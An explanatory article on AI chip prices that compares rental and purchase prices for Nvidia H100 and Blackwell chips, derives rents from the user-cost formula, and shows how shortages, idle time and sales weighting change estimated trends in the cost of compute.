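# Rental and purchase prices of AI chips, and why they give different trends in the cost of compute

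## The different prices of an AI chip

An AI chip, also called an AI accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU). Companies that train or run AI models either buy chips or rent them from cloud providers, which keep the chips in data centres and sell access over a network. Rental is usually measured in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is the use of one chip for one hour. Economists and forecasters use chip prices to estimate how fast computing gets cheaper, and the results depend a good deal on which price they use.

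The price of an Nvidia H100, which reached the market in 2022–2023, depends on how it is measured. In mid-October 2026, an hour of H100 time cost $2.74 by one measure of completed rentals, $3.53 at the median advertised rate, and $6.88 on Amazon's public price list. Sellers of new H100s were asking between about $22,000 and $41,000 per chip, depending on how much other equipment came with it.

### Buying the chip

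The H100 has no public list price, so every purchase price is either an estimate or a seller's asking price. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that buyers paid $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025 for the bare module, meaning the accelerator without a server. Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI* reports a wider range for the retail price, $25,000 to $40,000, and finds that it was steady from mid-2024 into early 2026.

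A bare module has to be installed in a server before it can be used, and H100 servers usually hold eight. Hashrate Index's *Announcement* of a new price series for AI hardware, which was online by the start of September 2026, gives a median asking price of $324,438 for a new eight-H100 server, or $40,555 per chip. The median for a refurbished one was $246,000, or $30,750 per chip. A new board carrying the eight chips and little else was on offer for $179,000, or $22,375 per chip. Processors, memory, storage, the case, assembly and the seller's margin therefore account for close to half the price of a new server.

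These are asking prices, and actual sale prices may well be lower. The highest asking price for a new H100 server is 1.7 times the lowest. Still, both $22,000 and $41,000 are defensible figures for the price of an H100 in autumn 2026, and using the lower one gives 1.8 times as much computing per dollar as using the higher one. The choice matters less for a trend over time, provided the study uses prices for the same item throughout.

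### Renting it by the hour

A rental price covers much more than the chip. The simplest kind is the on-demand price, a posted hourly rate with no commitment. *Amazon EC2 On-Demand Pricing*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, explains that customers pay by the hour or second and avoid the work of planning, buying and maintaining hardware. The chips also come with a share of a large server. DoiT's *AWS EC2 p5.48xlarge*, a page of specifications and prices from June 2026, lists 192 virtual processors, about two terabytes of memory and 30 terabytes of storage alongside the eight H100s in Amazon's machine. The rate also has to cover the building, electricity, cooling and repairs.

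*H100 Rental Prices Compared* (IntuitionLabs, 2025), a survey of price lists last checked on 10 October 2026, lists that machine at $55.04 an hour on demand, or $6.88 per chip. The rate applies in Virginia, Ohio and Oregon; in Northern California Amazon charges $8.60 per chip. DoiT recorded the same $55.04 in June, and Holori's *AWS p5.48xlarge Price* lists it for April, so Amazon's posted rate apparently did not change for nearly half a year.

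Amazon is a hyperscaler, one of the very large general cloud companies. The others that rent out H100s charge still more on demand for an eight-chip server: $10.00 per chip-hour at Oracle, $11.06 at Google and $12.29 at Microsoft. Neoclouds are smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025) tracked 209 providers in *ClusterMAX™ 2.0*, a rating of GPU clouds by the research firm SemiAnalysis. In the October survey by IntuitionLabs, the neocloud CoreWeave charged $6.16 per H100-hour, Nebius $4.50 and Lambda $3.99. Prices are lower still on marketplaces where independent owners list idle chips. An unverified host on one marketplace, Vast.ai, was offering an H100 for about $1.68 an hour.

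Some of this spread arises because Nvidia makes the H100 in several versions. The neocloud Runpod charges $3.99 an hour for the SXM version, which sits on the eight-chip boards, and $2.89 for the PCIe version, which plugs into an ordinary server slot. A price for "an H100" that leaves out the version can be off by a quarter or more, even when the terms are the same.

The two market-wide figures, $2.74 and $3.53, come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The $2.74 figure is the 16 October value of an index of transaction prices, meaning what renters actually paid, and was up 4.6% from 30 days earlier. The index covers rentals of the SXM version at neoclouds and gives more weight to larger rentals. The $3.53 figure is the median of 36 advertised on-demand rates from 34 providers for the week of 12–18 October, and was still preliminary when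 EconoTimes reported it. Because nearly every provider has only one rate in the sample, a small company counts about as much as a large one in that median.

The 79-cent gap does not reliably measure the discount that customers get by bargaining. EconoTimes warns against comparing the two amounts directly, because they come from different data and different periods, and it names neither series. Published rental indexes often differ because of their coverage and methods rather than bargaining.

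### Commitment and interruption

Customers who commit to a longer rental usually pay less per hour. The price they agree to for a fixed term is called a contract price. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists rentals on demand and for terms of one, three, six, twelve and eighteen months, and two, three, four and five years. On the longer terms, customers typically pay about 25% in advance. Amazon's main version is the savings plan, which AWS describes as a commitment to a steady amount of usage for one or three years in return for a lower rate.

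Amazon also sells reserved blocks of time, which customers schedule and pay for in advance. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* gives $5.191 per H100-hour in US regions before the October 2026 revision, and IntuitionLabs found $5.970 after it, a rise of 15%. The on-demand rate for the same machine was $6.88 in June and October, so a researcher who followed only that rate would have recorded no change. AWS says it updates the block prices regularly in line with supply and demand.

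The spot price is the price of renting spare capacity that the provider may take back. According to AWS's *Best practices for Amazon EC2 Spot*, the only difference between a spot server and an on-demand one is that Amazon can interrupt the spot server with two minutes' notice, and spot servers can cost up to 90% less. In the name of SemiAnalysis' index, "spot" seems to mean short-term rental more generally.

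The table below compares rental prices under different terms at three hyperscalers, in dollars per H100-hour on an eight-chip server. The Google and Microsoft figures and Amazon's on-demand price are from IntuitionLabs' check in October 2026. Amazon's commitment prices are from Holori in April, and its spot price is from DoiT in June.

| Terms | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| On demand | $6.88 | $11.06 | $12.29 |
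| One-year commitment | $4.33 | $7.67 | about $7.90 |
| Three-year commitment | $2.97 | $4.86 | about $5.40 |
| Spot | from $2.07 | $6.29 | $2.27 |

The discount for a three-year commitment is 56% or 57% at all three companies, but spot discounts range from 43% at Google to 82% at Microsoft. At Google, a spot hour costs more than an hour under a three-year commitment. Even within Amazon's Virginia region, DoiT found spot prices from $2.07 to $6.80 per chip across six groups of data centres on the same day. A single spot quote is therefore weak evidence of the general price of H100 time, because it depends heavily on how much capacity was idle in one place.

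### The price of a chip and the price of computing

Researchers usually measure how fast computing gets cheaper by performance per dollar, which is computing speed divided by price. Epoch AI measures a chip's speed as its peak number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the number format, so that chips using different formats can be compared. It then divides the combined speed of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by the money spent on them. By this measure, performance per dollar grew about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation.

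A yearly growth rate converts into a doubling time. If performance per dollar grows at a rate g, then after t years it has grown by a factor of (1 + g)^t. Setting that factor equal to 2 and solving for t gives

t = ln 2 / ln(1 + g).

At 49% growth a year, performance per dollar doubles in about 1.7 years (ln 2 / ln 1.49). Epoch AI's uncertainty range of 36% to 66% a year corresponds to doubling times of 2.3 to 1.4 years. The price of a fixed amount of computing is the inverse of performance per dollar, so at 49% growth it falls by about 33% a year (1 − 1/1.49).

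"AI chips are getting cheaper" can mean that a given chip, such as the H100, costs less than it did last year, or that a given amount of computing costs less when buyers can switch to better chips as they arrive. In Epoch AI's data, the H100's performance per dollar rose by only a quarter between early 2023 and late 2025, because its estimated price fell slightly and inflation lowered that price further in real terms. By late 2025, Nvidia's newer GB300 delivered 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as the H100. Most of the 49% annual gain in performance per dollar came from buyers moving to newer chips.

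The two prices can also move in opposite directions. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the one-year contract price of an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, an increase of 38%. Now suppose that a renter could get only H100s at the first date, and that by the second a newer chip, four times as fast, was available for $5.00 an hour. (The newer chip's speed, price and timing are invented for the example.)

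| | October 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One hour of an H100 | $1.70 | $2.35 |
| One hour of the newer chip | not available | $5.00 |
| Cheapest way to do one H100-hour of work | $1.70 | $1.25 |

Renting an H100 now costs 38% more, but a renter who switches to the newer chip can get the same work done for 26% less than it used to cost on an H100. This saving is available only if the renter can get the newer chip at the price used here and their software runs four times as fast on it.

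How much a new chip lowers the price of computing also depends on whether the comparison uses purchase or rental prices. Hashrate Index lists a new server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips at $68,035 per chip, 1.68 times the price per chip of a new H100 server. At about the same time, before the October revision, AWS was charging $14.04 an hour for a B300 in a reserved block and $5.191 for an H100, or 2.7 times as much for the B300. Leaving running costs aside, a buyer gets cheaper computing from the B300 if it does the work more than 1.68 times as fast as the H100, while a renter of those blocks needs it to be more than 2.7 times as fast. The gain in performance per dollar is therefore 1.6 times as large at purchase prices as at rental prices, whatever the difference in speed. The exact factor deserves little weight because it comes from one pair of chips and compares asking prices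 with a single provider's rates, but the gap is large enough to change an estimated trend.

Researchers who want to follow either price over time usually need an index, which combines many quotes or deals into one figure for a standard product. CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026), a draft method, defines that product as one SXM H100 rented on demand. Every hour, the index averages quotes from a panel of neoclouds and marketplaces, with each provider's weight capped at 25% and hyperscalers excluded. Such an index tracks the price of a fixed chip. Tracking the price of computing also requires adjusting for quality, because otherwise a customer's move from a $40,555 H100 to a $68,035 B300 would count as a 68% price increase, even though the B300 can do more work.

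## How a rental price follows from a purchase price

A company that rents out chips has to recover the cost of owning them. Economists call the cost of owning an asset for one period its user cost, which consists of the interest on the money tied up in the asset and the value the asset loses during that period. If cloud providers compete freely, the rental price of a chip should settle near its user cost plus the expense of running it. A higher rent would draw in new providers, and a lower one would stop existing providers from replacing their chips. The user cost therefore connects rental prices with purchase prices and explains why the two can fall at different speeds.

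Economists needed a formula for the rental price because firms often use their own machines and pay no rent. *The Measurement of Capital*, a chapter from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, notes that such implicit rents typically go unobserved. They have to be worked out from the price of the machine. The same is true when an AI company trains models on its own chips.

### The user-cost formula

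Suppose an investor buys a chip at price q, rents it out for a year and then sells it. In a bank, the money would have earned interest at a rate r, so the investor needs to end the year with q(1 + r). Part of that comes from selling the chip, but for less than q. Wear destroys a share δ of the chip's working capacity, and the market price of an unworn chip of the same type falls by a share f. The resale therefore brings in q(1 − δ)(1 − f), and the year's rent c has to supply the rest:

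c = q(1 + r) − q(1 − δ)(1 − f).

Multiplying this out leaves a term δf, which is small if the chip hardly wears. Without it, the formula becomes

c = q(r + δ + f).

The yearly rent equals the purchase price times the sum of interest, wear and the expected fall in price.

Jorgenson (1967), in *The Theory of Investment Behavior*, reached the same result from the other end. An asset is worth the discounted value of all the rents it will earn, so its price at time s is

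q(s) = ∫ₛ^∞ e^(−(r+δ)(t−s)) c(t) dt.

Later rents count for less, both because of interest and because the asset has worn by then. Differentiating with respect to s gives q̇ = (r + δ)q − c, where q̇ is the rate at which the price changes, and rearranging gives

c = q(r + δ) − q̇.

A falling price makes q̇ negative, so subtracting it adds to the cost. The integral also shows that rents and purchase prices affect each other. Providers set rents to cover the purchase price, but buyers base what they pay for a chip on the rents they expect from it.

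Jorgenson first derived the user cost in 1963, and he and Robert Hall added a detailed treatment of corporate tax in 1967 (Chodorow-Reich, 2026, *The Neoclassical Theory of Firm Investment and Taxes*). Tax multiplies the user cost by (1 − Γ)/(1 − τ), where τ is the tax rate and Γ is the tax saved per dollar of investment. A firm that can deduct the full price of a chip immediately saves τ on each dollar, so Γ equals τ and the factor is 1. US law made immediate deduction of equipment permanent in 2025. If slower deductions were worth 90% as much, a 21% tax rate would raise the required rent by about 3%, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

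The term for price changes matters much more. Lecture notes from City College Kolkata describe how Jorgenson treated capital gains as temporary and dropped q̇ from the formula. *The Hall-Jorgenson Model of Investment*, another set of lecture notes, also assumes constant prices to simplify the algebra. Ignoring price changes may be acceptable for a warehouse, but AI chips lose value mainly through obsolescence, as better chips arrive, so f is probably the largest term for them.

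It is also the hardest to measure, because f is a forecast. Using the actual price change instead can give absurd results. If interest is 10% and a chip's resale price rises by 15% over the year, the formula gives a negative rent. No provider would have charged that, since nobody expected the price to rise.

### A $30,000 chip

In this example, a provider buys a chip for $30,000, with interest at 10% a year, and rents it out for 80% of the year, or 7,008 hours. The table compares two expectations about how much value the chip will lose, and leaves out running costs.

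| | Expected loss of 30% a year | Expected loss of 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Loss of value | $9,000 | $3,000 |
| User cost per year | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| User cost per rented hour | $1.71 | $0.86 |

The purchase price is the same in both columns, but one owner needs twice the rent of the other. Dropping the price term would be even worse, because if none of the 30% loss came from wear, only interest would remain, or $0.43 an hour.

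A 30% loss is a reasonable starting point. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026), a cost model for AI-generated content, fitted a trend to Epoch AI's hardware data and found that the purchase price of a unit of 16-bit computing speed fell by about 30% a year. Chips already in service compete with the cheaper new ones, so their value should fall at roughly the same pace. For work that can use the lowest-precision number format each chip supports, the price fell by about 41% a year. An owner who expected to lose 41% would need $2.18 an hour.

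The formula gives the rent for a single year, and the required rent falls in later years as the chip's price falls. At a 30% yearly loss, it is $12,000 in the first year, $8,400 in the second and $5,880 in the third. A flat three-year contract with the same present value would charge $8,955 a year, or $1.28 an hour over 7,008 hours. That is 25% below the first-year rate, at no loss to the provider. A customer who commits to a chip full time also pays for the idle hours, and over all 8,760 hours the same contract comes to $1.02 an hour, 40% below the first-year rate. Much of the apparent discount for long commitments may therefore reflect expected obsolescence and idle time. The hyperscalers' three-year discounts are larger, at 56–57%, so their on-demand rates probably allow for more idle time, a higher margin, or both.

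### Idle time and running costs

The rent also has to cover running costs such as electricity and repairs. If h is the number of hours rented per year and m is the running cost per rented hour, then

hourly rent = q(r + δ + f)/h + m.

Commercial cost models use much the same inputs. SemiAnalysis' *AI Cloud TCO Model*, for example, combines the server's price and power consumption with the costs of electricity, capital and colocation (space in someone else's data centre).

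*Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026), a paper on how AI companies bill for computing, assumes that an eight-GPU server costs $285,000 and that networking and storage add 18%. The owner pays this off in equal instalments over five years at 9.33% interest. Operations cost 3.5% of the capital each year, and hosting costs $150 a month per kilowatt. On these assumptions, capital makes up about 73% of the cost before electricity, hosting 17% and operations 10%. The cost per busy GPU-hour is $1.90 if the chips are busy 90% of the time, $2.40 at 70% and $3.40 at 50%. In these hypothetical scenarios, a fall from 90% to 50% use raises the required rent by about 80%, even though the server's price stays the same.

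Equal instalments come to about 26% of the purchase price per year, while the user cost in the $30,000 example starts at 40% and then declines. Equal instalments suit an owner who wants the average cost over five years, but they are a poor guide to market rents in any one year.

Other calculations leave out whole terms. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates the cost of running AI models, spreads the price of a chip over three years of continuous use and adds electricity and 3% a year for maintenance. For a chip that costs 120,000 yuan, about $17,000, the result is $0.78 an hour. The estimate leaves out interest, which at 10% would add about $0.19 an hour in the first year. It also assumes that the chip is never idle. The paper notes that the hourly cost rises in proportion if it is, so at 70% use $0.78 becomes $1.11.

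### When rents and purchase prices fall together

Dividing the hourly rent by the purchase price gives

rent / q = (r + δ + f)/h + m/q.

Rents and purchase prices fall at the same rate only while the ratio between them stays constant. This happens if interest, wear, the expected fall in price and the number of rented hours hold steady, and running costs fall in proportion to the chip's price. Otherwise, the ratio stays constant only if changes in several of these terms happen to cancel out.

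Starting from $1.71 an hour, the required rent falls by 10% if interest drops from 10% to 6%, and by 25% if the expected yearly loss drops from 30% to 20%. It rises by a third if the share of hours rented falls from 80% to 60%.

These are one-off shifts in level, so they distort short trends much more than long ones. Suppose the expected loss falls from 30% to 10%, which halves the rent, while the purchase price stays the same. Spread over three years, this looks like a 21% yearly decline in rent, compared with 7% over ten years. Studies of H100 rents can cover only a few years, so the effect of such shifts can be larger than the underlying trend.

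Running costs can make the trends differ for longer. Suppose a new chip has the same purchase price, interest, expected loss and rented hours as the old one, but works twice as fast and costs twice as much per hour to run.

| | Old chip | New chip |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Relative speed | 1 | 2 |
| User cost per hour | $1.71 | $1.71 |
| Running costs per hour | $0.50 | $1.00 |
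| Rent per hour | $2.21 | $2.71 |
| Purchase price per unit of speed | $30,000 | $15,000 |
| Rent for one old-chip hour of work | $2.21 | $1.36 |

The purchase price of computing falls by 50%, but the rental cost falls by only 39%, because the new chip halves the capital cost of each unit of work and leaves the running cost unchanged. Capital made up 77% of the old rent, and half of 77% is about 39%. If the two chips came out two years apart, performance per dollar would have grown by 41% a year at purchase prices and 28% a year at rental prices.

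Repeating this step widens the gap, because running costs become a larger part of the rent each time. If speed and running costs double again while the purchase price stays the same, the rental cost of computing falls by 32%. The next doubling lowers it by 23%, whereas the purchase price per unit of speed halves each time.

In practice, the size of the effect depends on energy efficiency. If the new chip cost no more per hour to run than the old one, the rental cost would also fall by exactly half. The $0.50 in the example is not too high, since the assumptions in *Who Pays for Thinking?* imply about $0.65 per busy hour for hosting and operations, before electricity.

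### How a new chip sets the rent of an old one

Once renters can get the new chip for $2.71 an hour, they have no reason to pay more than $1.36 for an old chip that does half the work. If the new chip is s times as fast, the most an owner can charge for the old one is

rent of old chip = rent of new chip / s.

The owner of the old chip then pays $0.50 in running costs and keeps $0.86, half the $1.71 it earned before. The chip still works as well as it did, so the entire loss is due to obsolescence. Its resale price must also fall, because the price of an asset depends on its future rents.

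An old chip loses even more value if the new one is also more efficient. Suppose the new chip costs only $0.50 an hour to run, so that it rents for $2.21. The old chip can then rent for at most $1.11, which leaves its owner $0.61 after running costs. Its net earnings have fallen by 65%, although the new chip is only twice as fast. If the new chip were five times as fast with the same running costs, the old chip could rent for at most $0.44 an hour. That is less than it costs to run, so its owner would do better to switch it off. The growth of performance per dollar at purchase prices can therefore understate how fast older chips lose value.

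The relevant speed is what renters get on their own work. A renter whose job runs only 1.5 times as fast on the new chip could justify paying up to $1.81 an hour for the old one. If enough customers have such jobs, an old chip's rental price can take longer to fall.

### Using service prices in place of asset prices

Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, use the link between rents and purchase prices to fill a gap in national statistics. Firms that use AI through the cloud see the price of the service but not the purchase price of the assets behind it. Bontadini and colleagues reason that a competitive owner will charge a rent equal to the user cost. If the required return and depreciation stay constant, the rent falls at the same rate as the purchase price, so statisticians can use the decline in the service price to measure the decline in the asset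 price.

The service price here is what AI companies charge per token, a chunk of text that a model reads or writes. The data cover 21 model releases between March 2023 and March 2026, and the estimate uses 19 of them. Token prices fell by 24.5% a year, or by 38.5% after adjusting for the models' growing capability.

The method is a sensible response to missing data, and the draft presents the index as a proof of concept. The index is meant to cover software, data and computing together, so it is not an index of chip prices. Bontadini and colleagues also give less weight to models that launched at premium prices, since those prices probably included a large markup. This reduces some of the effect of weak competition on the estimate.

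The proxy requires the expected rate of decline in the asset's price to be constant, as well as the required return and the rate of depreciation. In the draft's main formula, the expected decline has a minus sign, so a faster expected fall would lower the rent. The draft's footnote implies a plus sign, as in Jorgenson's formula. The sign makes no difference to the proxy as long as the rate of decline stays constant, but Bontadini and colleagues report that price declines and capability gains both sped up around April 2024.

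The resulting error could be substantial. Suppose that interest was 10%, the asset did not wear, and owners raised their expected yearly loss in value from 25% to 45% over the three years. The yearly rent would rise from 35% to 55% of the purchase price. If the service price fell by 38.5% a year, the asset price would then have fallen by about 47% a year. Nobody has measured what owners expected, so the true error could be smaller or larger.

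A token price also has to cover the cost of two assets with very different useful lives, the trained model and the chips it runs on. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked weekly sales of AI models on the marketplace OpenRouter. A leading model lost 96% of its share of revenue within a year, mostly to newer models from rival companies, whereas cloud companies spread the cost of their chips over five or six years. The market grew about twelvefold over the same period, and the typical leading model still on sale after a year earned about as much as before, so the 96% figure should not be used directly in the user-cost formula. Still, such a rapid loss of share means that token prices can change for reasons that have little to do with hardware.

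The measured fall in price also depends on the data used. Zhang and colleagues found that the quality-adjusted price of using AI models fell by about 70% a year, much faster than the 38.5% in Bontadini and colleagues. The price of a GPU-hour would be a closer proxy for the price of a chip than the price of a token, because it involves only one kind of asset, but it would still include running costs. In the example with the two chips, a statistician who used rents would record a 39% fall in the price of chips when the price had actually fallen by 50%.

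### Rents in a shortage

The user-cost formula assumes that anyone who sees a profit in renting out chips can buy more of them at the going price. During a shortage, they have to wait. In February 2024, when demand for Nvidia's chips far exceeded supply, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors "We allocate fairly" (Robison, 2024). South (2026) describes the same policy two years later. Huang said Nvidia "never" sells chips to the highest bidder, and the company keeps its prices fixed when demand jumps so that customers planning data centres can predict their costs. According to a report reposted on SemiWiki, a chip industry forum, Nvidia looks at customers' forecasts and purchase orders, checks whether their data centres are ready, and then fills orders in the sequence they arrived. Later in 2026, Huang said that supply was still constrained (Herald Business, 2026).

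This is Nvidia's own account of its pricing, but it fits the slow decline in Epoch AI's estimates of the H100's purchase price.

If the purchase price does not rise during a shortage, the hourly rent rises until customers want only as many hours as providers can supply. The $30,000 chip in the earlier example, with running costs of $0.50 an hour, needs a rent of $2.21 an hour. If the shortage raises the market rent to $3.00, the owner earns an extra $0.79 an hour, or $5,520 a year. Economists call this extra income a scarcity rent. Competition would normally remove it, but new providers cannot get the chips.

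A chip that is ready to use is then worth more than Nvidia charges for it. Suppose everyone expects the shortage to last a year and the chip to be worth $21,000 afterwards, the same as if there had been no shortage. During that year, the chip earns $17,520 after running costs. At 10% interest, the earnings and the resale value together are worth about $35,000 today, so a place at the front of Nvidia's queue is worth about $5,000 per chip. The user-cost formula still holds if q is the $35,000 value of a chip available now, but not if q is the official price. There is a similar gap for consumer cards. PC Gamer reports that Nvidia's RTX 5090, which can handle smaller AI jobs, launched at $1,999 and later sold for around $4,000 or more.

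Rents on data-centre chips can be far above the user cost. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) examines Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs that costs about $3 million, or about $41,700 per chip. A year's rent at average on-demand rates is much more than the capital cost plus a year of operating costs. Recovering the price of the rack alone within a year of non-stop rental would take $4.76 per chip-hour, while the user cost at 10% interest and a 30% loss in value is only $1.90. Not all of the difference is scarcity rent, because the comparison uses posted rates, though many renters negotiate a lower price, and assumes the rack is rented all year, though on-demand customers come and go.

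A shortage also raises the rent of older chips, because the new chips that would normally hold it down are expensive or unavailable. If the new chip in the earlier example rents for $4.00 instead of $2.71, the owner of an old chip half as fast can charge $2.00 instead of $1.36. According to PC Gamer, Huang told the World Economic Forum that rents were rising even for chips two generations old. Rental indexes also rose during 2026.

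Shortages therefore affect rental trends in a way that official purchase prices don't reflect. When the shortage in the example ends, the rent drops 26%, from $3.00 to $2.21, while Nvidia's price stays at $30,000. A rental series that starts in a shortage and ends after it will overstate how fast computing gets cheaper, and one that ends in a shortage will understate it.

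## Studies that use purchase prices

Long-run estimates of how fast computing gets cheaper are usually based on purchase prices, because these react less to shortages than rents do and researchers can trace them back to 2006. Estimates of growth in performance per dollar range from 26% to 49% a year. After five years, a dollar would buy 3.2 times as much computing at the lowest rate and 7.3 times as much at the highest.

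### One price per chip

Most of the studies give each chip a single price, usually its launch price. The researcher divides the chip's speed by this price, takes the logarithm and fits a straight line by release date:

ln(speed / price) = a + bt,

where t is the release date in years. Performance per dollar then grows by e^b − 1 a year. Each chip counts once, whether its maker sold a thousand or a million of them.

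In 2022, Epoch AI applied this method to 470 GPUs that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021. It measured speed as the number of operations per second on 32-bit numbers. Numbers with more bits are more precise but take longer to process. Performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72 years), or grew by about 33% a year.

The result depended on which GPUs were in the sample. For 26 GPUs that researchers had used for machine learning, performance per dollar doubled every 2.07 years, or grew 40% a year. For the 57 GPUs with the best performance per dollar in each month, it doubled every 2.95 years, or grew 26% a year. Epoch AI doubted that machine-learning hardware had improved faster than other GPUs. Laboratories may have spent more on top GPUs over time, which would make the trend steeper even if the hardware had not improved any faster.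 The interval for the 26 GPUs was also wide, from 1.54 to 3.13 years. Epoch therefore preferred a figure of about 2.5 years, which others have continued to use, including Our World in Data in *Scaling up* (2025).

An update, Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), gave similar doubling times of 2.1 years for 33 machine-learning chips and 2.5 years for general GPUs. But some of its prices came from rents. For chips with no launch price, such as Google's TPUs (tensor processing units), Epoch AI took Google Cloud's hourly rates on 3 July 2023 and subtracted an assumed 40% profit margin. For the other chips, it spread the launch prices over two years to make them comparable.

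If Google's real margin was 20% of the rental rate, the cost of a rented chip was a third higher than the study assumed, and its performance per dollar was a quarter lower. The rates came from a single day in 2023, so the study gave chips that Google had rented out for years their 2023 price rather than their price at launch.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers only NVIDIA's data-centre chips. The sample has 102 GPUs from 2007 to 2025, with launch prices for 68 of them. Performance per dollar grew by 40.8% a year for 16-bit operations and 31.3% for 32-bit operations, without adjusting for inflation. For the fastest GPU of each year, growth was two to three percentage points lower because launch prices rose faster, by 22.7% a year compared with 14.8% for all the GPUs.

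Even for these chips, the launch price is hard to determine, because Nvidia usually doesn't announce one and large customers negotiate their own deals. Del Sozzo and colleagues call the launch price "more of a theoretical economic notion" than an official number. They took prices from hardware websites and earlier datasets, and approximated the B300's price from that of the eight-chip version.

Weighting is also a problem, even when the sample is limited to data-centre chips. The dataset lists six versions of the K40, an Nvidia GPU from the 2010s, as separate chips, and each version with a known price counts as much as the H100. Epoch's 2022 study merged versions with nearly identical specifications.

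### The price of a server

A buyer needs a whole server, so some researchers use the server's price instead of the chip's. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) presents one such series. For each generation, Epoch AI divides the launch price of a DGX, Nvidia's own eight-GPU server, by eight to get a price per GPU.

Server and module prices give different growth rates because the percentage that the rest of the server adds changes from one generation to the next. According to Epoch AI's notes on chip prices, a DGX server with eight A100s, the generation before the H100, launched in 2020 at $199,000, or about $25,000 per GPU. A bare A100 cost around $10,000 to $15,000 in 2022–2023. For the H100, the notes give about $34,000 per GPU in a server, compared with the $30,000 that Epoch assumes for the module in 2023.

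The H100 is about 3.2 times as fast as the A100 on Epoch's measure. It delivered 27% more performance per dollar than the A100 at module prices in early 2023, and about 130% more at the server prices. Part of this difference arises because the A100's server price dates from its launch and its module price from two or three years later.

Servers used to have the advantage of official list prices, but the DGX A100 may have been the last of Nvidia's leading AI products to have one. Later prices in any server series are therefore likely to be estimates too.

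Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), updated on 18 November, gives the latest long-run figure, a doubling time of roughly 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or 32% a year. It adds that Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100's, continues this pattern. But three months earlier, Epoch had estimated 49% for the years in which Blackwell arrived.

### Weighting chips by sales

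The August 2026 estimate differs from the earlier ones mainly in how much each chip counts. Epoch AI combined the prices and speeds of 24 chips with its estimates of how many units of each chip companies bought in each quarter. For a quarter Q, the formula is

performance per dollar(Q) = Σ speedᵢ × unitsᵢ(Q) / Σ priceᵢ × unitsᵢ(Q),

where i stands for each chip in turn. The result is an average in which each chip's weight is its share of spending.

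Such an average can rise even when no chip's price or speed changes. Suppose an old chip costs $30,000 and a new one, three times as fast, costs $40,000.

| | First quarter | Later quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Old chips sold | 900 | 100 |
| New chips sold | 100 | 900 |
| Total speed (old chip = 1) | 1,200 | 2,800 |
| Total spending | $31 million | $39 million |
| Speed per $1 million | 38.7 | 71.8 |

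Performance per dollar rises by 85% because buyers have moved to the new chip. In a study with one data point per chip, placed at its release date, the whole improvement would appear on the day the new chip came out.

The actual data look much like this example. The next table uses Epoch AI's quarterly figures to show how spending shifted between generations of Nvidia chips. The H100 row includes the H200, a version with more memory.

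| | Q1 2023 | Q2 2024 | Q4 2024 | Q2 2025 | Q4 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 share of spending | 48% | 70% | 51% | 14% | 1% |
| Blackwell share of spending | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% | 79% |
| Average performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.29 | 1.96 | 2.32 |

From 2023 to mid-2024, performance per dollar grew by only about 6% a year. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. On average, chips bought in 2024 gave 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more than those bought in 2024.

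A straight line fitted to the logarithms of all 12 quarterly averages, from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, gives the growth rate of 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. But a straight line does not fit this pattern well. Between the first and last quarters, the average rose about 2.5-fold in two and three-quarter years, or about 40% a year.

The interval probably understates the uncertainty about the long-run rate, because Epoch AI calculated it by repeatedly drawing random samples from the same 12 quarters, which contain only one big change of chip generation. If the series had ended in mid-2024, the trend would have looked almost flat.

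US export controls also lowered the average. Because the average is weighted by spending, it depends on what customers could legally buy as well as what chipmakers could produce. The H20, a much slower version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, accounted for about 10% of spending in the second quarter of 2024, although it offered only about a third as much performance per dollar. Without the H20, the average for that quarter would have been 8% higher.

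Sales weighting and release dates should give similar growth rates over a long enough period, if the delay between a chip's release and its mass adoption stays about the same. Over only three years, the result can depend mostly on the timing of a single switch from one chip to the next.

### How Epoch AI set the prices

Sales weighting still requires a price for every chip. For chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, Epoch AI used reported transaction prices, statements by executives and the value of known orders. Where it had only a range, it took the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of the lowest and highest prices.

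Epoch AI's notes give a price range of $33,000 to $42,000 for the GB200, the first Blackwell chip to sell in large numbers, with a geometric mean of about $37,000. The range for the GB300, an improved version, is $38,000 to $49,000. Some of the evidence is for complete racks of 72 chips, so Epoch AI had to estimate how much of the price was for networking and other equipment.

All but one of the 24 entries keep the same price in every quarter, so the estimate misses any later price cuts. The exception is the combined entry for the H100 and H200, whose price falls from $30,000 to $26,000 over the three years.

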